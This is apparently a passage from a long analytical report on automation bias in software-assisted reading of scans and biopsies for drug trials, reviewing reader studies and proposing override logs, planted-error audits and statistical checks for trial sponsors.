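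Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested both kinds with a commercial mammography program. Ten readers from the British screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read them again with the program's marks. The researchers deliberately included many of the program's mistakes: 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy women it flagged. *Radiology* published the full study on July 14, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

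On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. With the software, they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

With the software, readers recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged, as median specificity for this group rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers concluded that readers may dismiss false marks, and they advised manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers. However, they warned against simply adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds on cases with no marks to 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

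Both results could also be due to the unaided round always coming first. If the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking gives some evidence against this. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' finding that viewing behaviour changed only on cases where the program was wrong. But the changes were tiny, and the readers had little experience with such software. The fall in sensitivity is large enough to take seriously, though its exact size is uncertain.

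For a drug trial, the result matters most when the software also searches for new lesions, which are a common cause of disputes over progression. If the software misses a new lesion and the reader searches less carefully because of it, the trial may record progression one visit late. This risk should be lower with software that only measures lesions the reader has already chosen, because the absence of other marks doesn't suggest that the rest of the scan is clear.

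### Two readers with the same starting value

A large reader study published in July 2026 is closer to a central reader's work because it used RECIST. According to Fraunhofer MEVIS's *OncoChange improves RECIST assessment*, Max de Grauw of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands led the study, and the German research institute Fraunhofer MEVIS developed the software.

De Grauw and colleagues used follow-up CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis from 212 cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals, with 539 lesions in total. The 23 readers (15 radiologists and eight radiology residents) came from 11 institutions in several countries. They read under three conditions: without help, with the software's measurements, and with measurements that another radiologist had made earlier without software. The researchers told the readers that all the measurements they were given came from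 AI, so the reputation of the source could not influence them.

| Result | Unassisted | With the software's values | With the radiologist's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on RECIST response | Baseline | 7.7 points higher | 13.3 points higher |
| Cases where readers' sums of diameters differed by more than 20% | 43.4% | 28.3% | 17.4% |

EMJ's *ECR 2026* (2026) gives the figures in the bottom row. The software also cut reading time by 36 seconds per patient, or about a third.

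Readers using the software agreed more often on the patient's response, but their measurements of single lesions were slightly further from the experts'. Variability against the expert reference standard increased by 1.32 mm (uncertainty range 0.83 to 1.91 mm). For the change in the sum of diameters, the software made no meaningful difference (−0.38 mm, range −1.57 to 0.72 mm).

A shared starting value could make readers agree more while making them less accurate. Suppose experts measure a lesion at 24 mm, and two readers working alone measure it at 22 and 26 mm. The software then shows both readers 29 mm, and each moves halfway towards it, recording 25.5 and 27.5 mm. The gap between them shrinks from 4 mm to 2 mm, but their average error grows from 2 mm to 2.5 mm. Anyone who looked only at agreement would think the software had improved the readings.

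The arm with the radiologist's values strengthens this explanation. Agreement rose there too, apparently by more, although no algorithm had produced the values. At least part of the gain therefore probably comes from giving two readers the same starting number. The radiologist's values may have worked better because they were more accurate and left readers less to correct, or because they were more like the readers' own measurements would have been.

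The readers may have kept the values because they examined each one and judged it reasonable, so this evidence does not prove that they anchored. The researchers could investigate this with their existing data by looking at lesions where the software and the radiologist differed by several millimetres. If readers anchored, their measurements should cluster around whichever value they saw. Clustering would not show which group was right, so the researchers would also need a standard more reliable than another radiologist's measurement.

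The saving of 36 seconds also suggests that the task was narrow. If 36 seconds was a third of the reading time, an unassisted reading took a little under two minutes, which leaves little time to choose target lesions and search a whole scan for new ones. The study therefore provides evidence about measuring lesions at follow-up, but much less about the rest of RECIST.

Unassisted readers also have a starting value, because in time-sequential reading they know what they measured at the previous visit. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, a review of radiologists' mistakes, observes that radiologists tend to confirm the earlier measurement, and explains that this is how a reader can call growing tumours stable visit after visit. Software that measures afresh at each visit might even weaken that habit. But it also gives two readers the same starting value, whereas their own previous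 measurements differ.

### Planted errors in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with planted errors. Radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms; the suggestions for the first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

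| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each of these large falls may reflect the benefit of right suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and the radiologists' unaided scores are unknown. The error rate, 12 in 40, was also far higher than a sponsor would accept from a program in a trial. The experiment shows that even very experienced specialists can follow wrong advice, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often central readers would.

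In a more recent experiment with subtler errors, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan moved 30% of a program's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. Six breast radiologists, unaware of the changes, read 200 mammography examinations alone and, at least a month later, with the program. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making a decision. The rate was 41.7% for the two least experienced readers and 30.0% for the two most experienced.

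Scores that are off by one category are particularly relevant to trials, because a reader may find them too plausible to question. Even a reader who noticed such an error would have to leave it uncorrected under AIM-NASH's acceptance rule.

Experience protected readers better in a study of brain scans than in Dratsch's study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 patients, with and without software. On scans where the software had wrongly marked a normal vessel, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Moderately experienced readers' ratings fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers' stayed at 19. This could be because experts find it easier to recognise a harmless bend in an artery than to choose between two neighbouring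 grades of suspicion, as Dratsch's readers had to. With three readers in each group, the difference may also be due to the individuals.

### Tumour-cell estimates under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, and estimating it is closer to measurement than to a yes-or-no diagnosis. Fifteen of the participants had more than 15 years' experience. Each participant assessed 20 images alone and the same 20 two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen. In each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds for each of half the images.

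The program and its mistakes were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and considerably off on the rest, mainly because many of those came from laboratories whose images it had not been trained on.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, with the program | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average movement towards the program's value (0 = none, 1 = all the way) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
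| Correct estimates that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 estimates | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The program helped overall. Participants moved about halfway towards its value, which is close to the benchmark for sensible use of advice. They moved less when its advice was poor, so they were using some judgement, but they never ignored poor advice altogether. Time pressure made them rely on the program more. It did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but the resulting mistakes were larger.

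The pathologists' assisted estimates were clearly closer to the truth on average, but there was no matching gain in accuracy at the threshold for one genetic test, which requires at least 25% tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of this threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a pathologist crossed the threshold to agree with the program. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RECIST and biopsy endpoints also depend on thresholds, so a sponsor should check how often readers choose the correct category as well as their average error.

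Rosbach and colleagues summarise the 38 wrong changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies that they cite. The figure looks much lower than the 36.1% in Milan, mostly because the denominators differ. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted estimates, including those where the program was right, whereas Pesapane and colleagues divided by the readings with a planted error. Dividing the Milan study's 126 errors, which include those from readings where the advice came second, by all 1,200 readings with the program would give 10.5%. A sponsor who wants to know how often readers will catch the program's mistakes needs the rate among wrong outputs.

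The experiment also had no group that estimated twice without the program. A pathologist who first wrote 24% might have written 26% two weeks later anyway, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The measure of anchoring has the same problem, because people who look at an image again may move closer to the real percentage, and so closer to any accurate program's value, even if they cannot see that value.

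More experienced participants relied on the program less. Reliance fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up through four bands of experience, so it was 0.18 lower among people with over 15 years than among those with under five. Participants who were confident when working alone relied on the program slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. Readers' confidence in their assisted scores is therefore poor evidence that they have checked those scores.

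An earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), points out two artificial features of the design. The time pressure came from a clock on each image, whereas in practice it comes from a long list of cases. The participants may also have taken less care than they would with a patient's diagnosis.

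### How close these readers were to central readers

| Study | Readers | Images | Source of the values shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Grauw and colleagues | 15 radiologists and 8 residents | CT scans of 212 hospital patients | Real software, or another radiologist |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 60 selected mammograms | Real software |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 50 mammograms | Invented by the researchers |
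| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists | 200 examinations, half of them with cancer | Real software, with 30% of its outputs altered |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | 9 readers | Brain scans of 20 patients | Software, including its false marks |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | 20 small tissue images | Real software |

All six studies tested clinicians in an experiment rather than central readers scoring a trial in progress under an imaging charter. The pathologists in the AIM-NASH validation came closer to those conditions because they scored biopsies from drug trials, but those trials were already over.

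Central readers might do better. They are usually experienced, they are trained for one task under the charter, and no patient is waiting. But a central reader may score hundreds of similar images with a program that is nearly always right, and over time checking could start to feel pointless. Most of these experiments were too short to test that. Among experienced readers, results for commission errors range from no effect on aneurysm scans to a large effect in Dratsch's experiment, so we can't assume that expertise will protect a trial.

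### Remedies in the reading interface

A remedy for automation bias should do more than make readers suspicious of the software. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Rejecting too much advice can also worsen readings. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Wolfe on an eye-tracking study in which the software alone did better than radiologists using it. Wolfe thought those readers "could have had more faith" in the program.

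The Milan experiment tested whether scoring a case before seeing the software's output protects readers from its errors. In half of the readings with planted errors, the radiologists made their own assessment before the advice appeared. They still changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). When the wrong advice appeared first, radiologists followed it in 36.1% of readings. The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, since some readers who saw the advice first might have made the mistake anyway. With 180 readings in each group, the data are also compatible with a difference of ten percentage points either way. But there is no sign that scoring first gave these readers much protection.

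A trial could avoid the drift by analysing the locked first score, but it would lose any correction the software might have prompted. Either way, the reader has to measure everything unaided, which uses up most of the time the software was meant to save.

A compromise would let readers revise a locked score only if they name what they had overlooked. This might help because readers don't always change their scores for that reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI, and their reasons for changing a category were split fairly evenly between having missed a finding that the software pointed out and trusting the software more than themselves. A charter could accept only the first reason, though readers might learn to give it even when it isn't true.

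The software could show its uncertainty by displaying "27 mm, probably between 21 and 33" instead of "27 mm". A reader who measured 22 mm would then have less reason to doubt their own measurement. Dratsch's team similarly proposed displaying a probability with each output, according to The ASCO Post's *AI-based decision support systems for mammography*. But *Is a score enough?* argues that without clear guidance on what an AI score means, radiologists interpret the same score differently and are open to anchoring.

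The evidence so far concerns accuracy more than behaviour. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that shows readers how reliable its interpretation is. Sensitivity was 93% with the system, and 94.6% of the women it cleared were free of cancer, but these figures do not show whether readers followed fewer wrong outputs. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes another team's work on predicting when a program's output is uncertain, so that the program offers help only where it is likely to be useful. Neither approach helps much when a program gives a wrong output with high confidence, or when it misses a lesion and so produces no measurement whose reliability could be rated.

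A reader who sees only the software's outline of a tumour can check whether it follows the edge without knowing whether the resulting diameter would count as progression. This approach seems sensible, but the outline can also bias the reader's measurement. If it extends 5 mm too far into collapsed lung, a reader who accepts it will record 27 mm instead of 22 mm, even without seeing the software's measurement.

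The nearest evidence comes from a third round in Milan, where readers saw the program's recommendation with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. They followed wrong advice about half as often, in 17.8% of readings when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. This is encouraging, but the heatmap round always came last, after the readers had seen the same examinations twice. The researchers had also altered the recommendations by hand. If the heatmaps still reflected the program's original output, they may have conflicted with the altered recommendations in a way they would not conflict with a real error. Because the heatmap appeared with the recommendation, the experiment did not test what happens when the number is hidden.

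Warning readers that the software can be wrong is probably not enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Practice on planted errors, with feedback, might work better, because readers would see their own mistakes. Dratsch's and Pesapane's teams both recommend teaching readers about AI, and Pesapane's proposes training on common failures and on cases where reader and software disagreed. Neither team's experiment tested these recommendations.

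An imaging contractor could test such training on scans from a completed trial. It would train half of its readers with planted errors and half without, then give both groups new scans with different errors and compare how many each group caught. It should also count how often each group changed a correct measurement, since readers who have just seen many errors may start to doubt correct measurements too. Some of the planted errors should be new lesions with the software's marks removed, because a reader who has only practised questioning the software's measurements may not notice a lesion it left unmarked.

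## What a record of overrides can and cannot show

A sponsor can test its readers before a trial starts, but it also needs to know how they treat the software's values once real scans arrive. It can look at the record of overrides, but the number of overrides depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on how carefully readers check it. It is therefore risky to conclude that readers are checking the values because they change 8% of them, or for a regulator to suspect that nobody is checking because readers change almost none.

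### What the log needs to contain

The log should have a row for every measurement, including those the reader accepts. Suppose the final sum of diameters for the lung cancer patient at week 16 is 61 mm. If the platform keeps only that number, an auditor cannot tell whether the reader measured 61 mm, accepted it from the software or moved to it from 59 mm. A fuller row for the same scan might look like this:

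| Entry | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Software's value and version | 61 mm, version 2.1 | Checking whether overrides became more common after an update |
| Reader's first value | 59 mm, locked | Measuring how far the reader moved after seeing the software's value |
| Final value | 61 mm | Identifying the number that the trial analyses |
| Reason for any change | "I left out part of the tumour's edge" | Separating corrected oversights from deference |
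| Time spent | 3 min 40 s | Finding unusually quick acceptances |
| Display order | Images first, software's value after the lock | Keeping independent first values apart from influenced ones |
| Reader and visit | Reader 7, week 16 | Comparing readers and looking for changes over time |
| Treatment arm | Blank until unblinding | Checking whether overrides favoured one treatment |

Statisticians should add the treatment arm only after the trial is unblinded, because staff who could see overrides by arm before then might work out which patients received the drug.

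In ordinary confirm-or-correct reading, readers don't record a score of their own before they see the software's number. A charter could require them to do so for a random tenth of the scans. This would take back some of the time saved, but it would give the auditor a sample of independent readings from the trial itself.

Rules that limit what a reader may change create another gap in the record. Under AIM-NASH's one-point rule, the log has the same entry for a pathologist who agrees exactly with the software and one who disagrees by a point. To distinguish them, the platform would have to record each pathologist's own score, even when the rule keeps the software's.

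Reading times are similarly ambiguous. A reader who accepts a value in five seconds may have been careless, or the lesion may have had a sharp edge that was quick to check.

### Two readers with the same override rate

Suppose two readers each review 1,000 measurements, of which the software got 100 wrong. Reader A changes 60 of the wrong values and 20 of the right ones. Reader B changes 10 of the wrong values and 70 of the right ones. For simplicity, assume that changing a wrong value always corrects it and changing a right value always makes it wrong.

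| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 80 (8%) | 80 (8%) |
| Changes that were correct | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Software errors accepted | 40 | 90 |
| Errors introduced by the reader | 20 | 70 |
| Final values that are wrong | 60 (6%) | 160 (16%) |

Without any reader, 10% of the values would have been wrong. Reader A improved the data and reader B made them worse, but both overrode values at the same rate. A sponsor that took frequent overrides as a sign of diligence would judge them equally diligent.

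The relationship between the rates is:

final error rate = software's error rate + override rate − 2 × share of all readings in which the reader corrects an error

For reader A, the final error rate is 10% + 8% − 12%, or 6%. For reader B, it is 10% + 8% − 2%, or 16%. With the same software and an override rate of 8%, the final error rate could be anything from 2%, if every change is a correction, to 18%, if none is. The log records the override rate, but the software's error rate and the share of overrides that are corrections have to come from another source.

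A reader's change to a measurement in millimetres can reduce the error without removing it. If the true sum of diameters is 57 mm and the reader changes it from 61 to 59 mm, the error has halved. For diameters, an auditor would do better to compare the average error before and after the reader's changes, and to count separately how many changes moved a patient into the right or wrong response category.

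### Cardiologists who could not tell software from sonographers

A blinded, randomised trial in heart imaging shows that a low rate of changes is hard to interpret, even in a careful experiment. It concerned the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. In many hospitals, a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) traces the ventricle on an echocardiogram to produce a preliminary value. A cardiologist then adjusts the tracing if necessary and signs the result.

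In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) tested whether software could do the tracing. They used 3,495 stored examinations from one American medical centre, after excluding 274 whose images were too poor for a sonographer to trace. They randomly assigned 1,740 examinations to be traced first by the software and 1,755 by a sonographer. The 25 sonographers had been in practice for an average of 14 years. Ten cardiologists then saw the full examinations, each with one tracing on it, without knowing whether the software or a sonographer had drawn it.

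The blinding worked well. When He and colleagues asked the cardiologists to guess the source, they were right for 32% of examinations, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest. To help disguise which tracings came from the software, the researchers had the software trace only one heartbeat, although it could have traced them all.

| | Software traced first | Sonographer traced first |
|---|---|---|
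| Cardiologist made any change | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Cardiologist changed the value by more than 5 percentage points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change, in percentage points | 2.79 | 3.77 |
| Change crossed 35%, a threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Cardiologist's median time | 54 s | 64 s |
| Average gap between the final value and an earlier cardiologist's reading, in percentage points | 6.29 | 7.23 |

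He and colleagues had chosen changes of more than 5 points as their main outcome. The difference of about 10 percentage points between the groups is far too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to explain.

The simplest explanation is that the software's tracings were better and needed less correction. The cardiologists may instead have deferred more to the software's tracings. They are unlikely to have done so because of the software's reputation, since they could not identify which tracings were its work, but they might still have trusted a tracing because it looked neat. The time saved is consistent with both explanations, since a cardiologist who makes fewer changes will finish sooner in either case.

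The rate of changes also depends on the size of the errors. Suppose the software is wrong by 4 points on 40 of every 100 hearts and sonographers are wrong by 8 points on 20 of them, so that the average error is the same. If cardiologists notice and fully correct only errors above 5 points, they will make large changes to 20 of the sonographers' values and none of the software's. The software will have the lower rate of changes, but all its errors will remain in the final values. Nothing in the trial suggests that this happened, but the main outcome could not have detected it.

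The last row of the table is useful because it compares the final values with earlier readings that neither of the trial's tracings could have influenced. Each earlier reading came from the original clinical report and was made by a cardiologist, possibly the same one who reread the examination in the trial. The final values were closer to these readings when the software had traced first, by nearly one percentage point on average.

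If those readings are a fair standard, the software's tracings led to better results, and this is the trial's best evidence for better proposals.

The closeness of the final values to the earlier readings is weaker evidence that the cardiologists were checking well. If the software's tracings were good, the values would have been close even if the cardiologists had accepted every tracing without looking. To measure what the cardiologists added, researchers would need to compare the unedited tracings with the earlier readings and see whether the edits narrowed the gap. The trial's main and secondary outcomes do not include that comparison.

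Both groups showed signs of anchoring. On average, final values differed by 3 or 4 points from the first tracing, but by 6 or 7 points from the earlier reading. He and colleagues attribute this contrast to anchoring on the first assessment. Some of it may instead arise because a cardiologist who edits a tracing starts from the same heartbeat, while the earlier reading may have used another one. A third group of cardiologists, reading without a tracing, would have helped to separate the two causes.

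The cardiologists changed the software's values by an average of 4.22 points on poor images and 2.01 on good ones, which suggests that they did not simply accept its output. They changed sonographers' values by an average of 4.27 and 3.51 points, respectively. The software therefore had no visible advantage on poor images, where a reader's intervention would be most needed in a trial.

Better proposals probably explain much of the result, but the trial can't show how much. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a later review, still reports the lower rate of changes under the heading "Measurement accuracy". Sponsors could easily make the same mistake and treat a low override rate in their own logs as a measure of accuracy.

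### Planting errors in the reading queue

An auditor can plant errors in the software's measurements to find out how often readers catch them. The imaging contractor takes scans from a completed trial whose measurements an expert panel has already settled. It alters some of the software's values, gives the scans invented patient numbers and mixes them into the normal queue. The readers know that the queue contains test cases but not which ones, and the contractor keeps the test results out of the current trial's data.

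Thirty planted errors would be enough to tell apart the two hypothetical readers above. Reader A would catch about 18 and reader B about 3. Allowing for chance, the auditor could put reader A's true detection rate between roughly 40% and 75%, and reader B's between roughly 3% and 26%.

The auditor also needs test cases with correct values, and far more of them, to measure how often readers wrongly change them. Reader A changes about 2% of correct values and reader B about 8%, so among 30 correct values the auditor would expect one change or none from reader A and two or three from reader B. The auditor would need several hundred such cases to tell the two readers apart with any confidence.

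A planted error must also resemble a real one. If the contractor changes a diameter from 22 to 27 mm but leaves the software's outline at 22 mm, a reader can catch the error from the mismatch. Some test cases should be new lesions without the software's mark. For AIM-NASH, planted errors must be at least two points, because pathologists could not reject smaller ones.

Some readers would have made the planted mistake even if they hadn't seen the software's values. The contractor can account for this by giving the same scans to other readers without those values and comparing the error rates.

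The frequency of planted errors is harder to get right. If one scan in three contains one, readers will become suspicious of the software and catch more errors than they normally would. At a realistic rate, such as one in 200, a reader would have to read 6,000 scans to see 30 errors. A contractor could pool results across trials that use the same software, but that would mix different kinds of patients.

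### Re-reading the values that readers accepted

Planted errors measure how readers respond to mistakes the auditor invented. To find out how many real mistakes remain in a trial, somebody has to reread the trial's images.

Re-reading only the overridden cases, which are few and already in dispute, would show whether each reader's changes removed more errors than they added. Reader A made 60 good changes and 20 bad ones, a net reduction of 40 errors, while reader B's changes added a net 60. But the re-read would miss every wrong value that a reader accepted. Reader A accepted 40 of these, two thirds of the errors left in that reader's data.

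A third reader might change only eight of 1,000 readings, six of them correctly. Those eight cases would look the same whether the software made eight errors in total or 100. With eight errors, the reader would have caught most of them and the final data would be excellent, but with 100, the reader would have missed 94.

The audit therefore has to include a random sample of accepted cases. The re-readers should not see the software's value or the final value, or know whether the first reader changed the software's value. Otherwise they may anchor on a value they have seen, or look harder at cases they know someone disputed.

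Suppose the auditor has all 80 of reader A's overrides re-read, along with a random 100 of the 920 accepted values. The re-readers find 20 errors among the overrides and 4 in the sample of accepted values. Because the sample covers only about one accepted value in nine, the auditor must scale up its error count before adding the two groups. Four per cent of 920 is about 37, so the estimated total is 57 errors, close to the true figure of 60.

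Four errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 1.6% to 9.8%, which puts the final error rate between roughly 3.5% and 11%. Re-reading 400 accepted values would narrow the range for the final error rate to about 4.5% to 8%, but assessing one reader this way would take a lot of specialist time. Most sponsors would probably have to pool results across readers and accept that the average could mask a poor reader's performance.

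All this assumes that the re-readers are right. If they wrongly disputed 5% of the correct values that reader A accepted, they would add 44 false errors to the 40 real ones. The problem is worse for liver biopsies, where two pathologists often give different grades. A panel's consensus is a safer standard than one re-reader. The same panel should re-score some biopsies that pathologists first read without software. If it disputes 20% of both the assisted and the unassisted scores, its disagreements are not evidence of a problem specific to assisted reading.

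The original reader can also re-read some of the same images several weeks later, without seeing the software's values. If these unaided scores are consistently further from the software's than the assisted scores were, the display probably influenced the reader. The auditor would also need pairs of unaided readings for comparison, as in the experiments on automation bias.

The AIM-NASH validation may already contain some data of this kind. EMA's opinion mentions a subset of slides (86 to 216, depending on the feature) that the same pathologist apparently scored both with and without the software. Agreement with the expert panel was clearly higher with the software for inflammation, and almost unchanged for steatosis and fibrosis. The opinion does not report how often each pathologist's own score was right when the software's was wrong, or which of the two then became the assisted score.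 Those results would be more revealing.

### Comparing readers, visits and treatment arms

If a trial assigns patients to readers at random, each reader should see a similar mix of images and software errors. A reader who overrides 15% of values while colleagues override 5% is therefore treating the software's values differently. The direction of the changes often suggests why. PathAI told EMA that pathologists in its validation studies scored too high or too low to varying degrees, depending on the feature and the grade. A pathologist who nearly always raises the software's ballooning grade may be applying a personal standard, while one who changes grades in both directions may be responding to particular slides.

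A change in the override rate over time is harder to interpret. If overrides fall from 8% in the first month to 2% in the tenth, readers may have become complacent, they may have learned that their early objections were mistaken, or the later scans may have been easier. If readers catch as many planted errors in the tenth month as in the first, complacency is unlikely. The auditor should separate the effect of the calendar date from that of the patient's visit, because a program might do well on baseline scans and badly on scans taken after treatment, whatever the month.

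After unblinding, statisticians should compare the direction of the overrides in each arm as well as their number. Suppose a trial has 200 patients on the drug and 200 on placebo, and overrides change the outcomes of 16 patients in each arm. On the drug, 12 of them become responders and 4 become non-responders. On placebo, 4 become responders and 12 become non-responders. The override rate is 8% in both arms, but the overrides have raised the drug's response rate by 4 percentage points and lowered the placebo's by 4, widening the gap by 8 points.

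That pattern would not prove that the readers were biased, because the software might make different mistakes on treated tissue and the readers might have corrected them. The statisticians would need the concealed re-readings from both arms to find out whether the 8 points were a correction or a distortion.

### EMA's advice on rejected slides

AIM-NASH has a particular form of this problem, because pathologists determine the scores of the slides they reject. EMA was concerned that a trial would then mix two methods of measurement. If pathologists rejected more slides in one arm than in the other, the mix would differ between the arms.

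EMA therefore advises drug companies to plan a sensitivity analysis. The most natural way to do this is to estimate the drug's effect twice, first using the software's score for every slide, including the rejected ones, and then replacing the rejected slides' scores with the pathologists'. If the two estimates are similar, the trial's result does not depend on whether the software or the pathologists scored the rejected slides.

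This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't show much when rejections are rare. In the AIM-NASH validation, the highest rate of two-stage disagreement was 1.83%, for fibrosis. If pathologists rejected slides at that rate in a trial with 150 patients in each of two arms and two biopsies per patient, they would reject about 11 of the 600 slides. If their scores changed the outcomes of four patients, three in the drug's favour and one against it, the estimated difference in response rates would move by 2 in 150, or 1.3 percentage points. The result would look reassuring almost regardless of how well the pathologists had checked the other 589 slides.

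EMA's wording also allows an analysis that compares the drug's effect among the rejected slides with its effect among the rest. With only 11 rejected slides, the estimate for that group would be close to worthless. Rejected slides are also likely to be unusual. Many will be badly stained or show signs of another disease, so the pathologists' scores for them may be unreliable too.

Actual rejections may be even rarer. EMA reports that they have so far occurred in "negligible numbers", but does not give a count, state how many slides were read or name the trials. The disagreement rates in its opinion come from the validation study. The opinion gives no override rate for AIM-NASH in a live trial, either overall or by reader or treatment arm.

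Even a precise figure would have several possible explanations. A low rejection rate could mean that the software is accurate, that the two-point threshold keeps rejections low even though the software is only moderately accurate, or that pathologists have stopped looking closely. PathAI's *More signal less noise* describes the tool's influence on readers as a benefit, because it "anchors pathologists to a consistent, validated definition" of the disease's features while leaving them able to override its scores. On that view, a low rejection rate means the tool is working as intended, so the rate cannot also be proof that the pathologists are an effective check on the tool.

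A sponsor could make EMA's analysis more informative by including the random sample of accepted slides that blinded pathologists re-read for the audit. Statisticians would estimate the drug's effect in the same patients twice, once with the accepted scores and once with the blinded scores. With 100 patients from each arm, the comparison would still be rough, but it would cover the kind of slides that supply nearly all of the trial's data.

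## How each design changes the noise and bias of an endpoint

Random reading errors add noise to the endpoint, so the trial needs more patients to detect the same effect. Systematic reading errors add bias, and if they differ between treatment arms, adding patients will not remove that bias. Each way of using software changes the noise and bias by different amounts, which simple algebra can roughly estimate.

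### The final value as a weighted average

The reader in an earlier example would have measured a lesion at 22 mm alone, but recorded 25 mm after seeing the software's 27 mm. That reader moved three fifths of the way towards the software. In general,

final value = *w* × software's value + (1 − *w*) × reader's own value

where *w* is the pull of the software, 0.6 in this case. Unassisted reading has a *w* of 0 and fully automated reading a *w* of 1. Confirm-or-correct reading falls in between, though AIM-NASH's one-point rule puts *w* at 1 for every score the pathologist accepts. If a trial averages a human reading and an independent software reading, the charter sets *w* at 0.5. Majority voting needs a different calculation.

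Subtracting the true size from both sides shows that the errors follow the same formula. The average error in the final value is therefore *w* times the software's average error plus (1 − *w*) times the reader's. If the software measures 5 mm too large on average, the reader is right on average and *w* is 0.64, the final values will be 3.2 mm too large on average.

Random errors partly cancel, so they combine differently. Statisticians describe their spread by the standard deviation (SD) or its square, the variance. Write *s* for the SD of the software's random errors and *r* for the SD of the reader's. If the two kinds of error are independent,

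error variance of the final value = *w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*r*²

Two readers who see the same software output share its error, which disappears when we subtract one reader's value from the other's. Only their own errors remain, each shrunk by the factor 1 − *w*:

variance of the difference between the readers = 2(1 − *w*)²*r*²

The table uses invented but plausible figures, with an SD of 4 mm for the reader and 3 mm for the software.

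| Pull of the software (*w*) | Error variance | Error SD | Variance of the difference between two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reader alone) | 16 | 4.0 mm | 32 |
| 0.28 | 9 | 3.0 mm | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 mm | 8 |
| 0.64 | 5.76 | 2.4 mm | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.5 mm | 1.3 |
| 1 (software alone) | 9 | 3.0 mm | 0 |

Measurements are most accurate when *w* equals *r*² ÷ (*r*² + *s*²), which is 16 ÷ 25, or 0.64. As *w* rises above 0.64, the measurements become less accurate, but agreement between readers keeps improving until it is perfect.

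### Why agreement is a poor guide to accuracy

The software's error, *s*, does not appear in the formula for the difference between readers. If its SD were 10 mm instead of 3 mm, the variance of the difference between two readers with a *w* of 0.64 would still be 4.1, but each reader's error variance would be 43, nearly three times that of a reader working alone. So a sponsor can't find the best *w*, or tell whether the software helps, by measuring how well assisted readers agree. The RECIST reader study shows that this is a practical concern, because assisted readers agreed more often but measured single lesions slightly less accurately.

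Disagreement is more informative when the readings are independent. The variance of the difference between a human reading and a concealed software reading is *r*² + *s*², or 25 here, so it rises if either reading becomes noisier.

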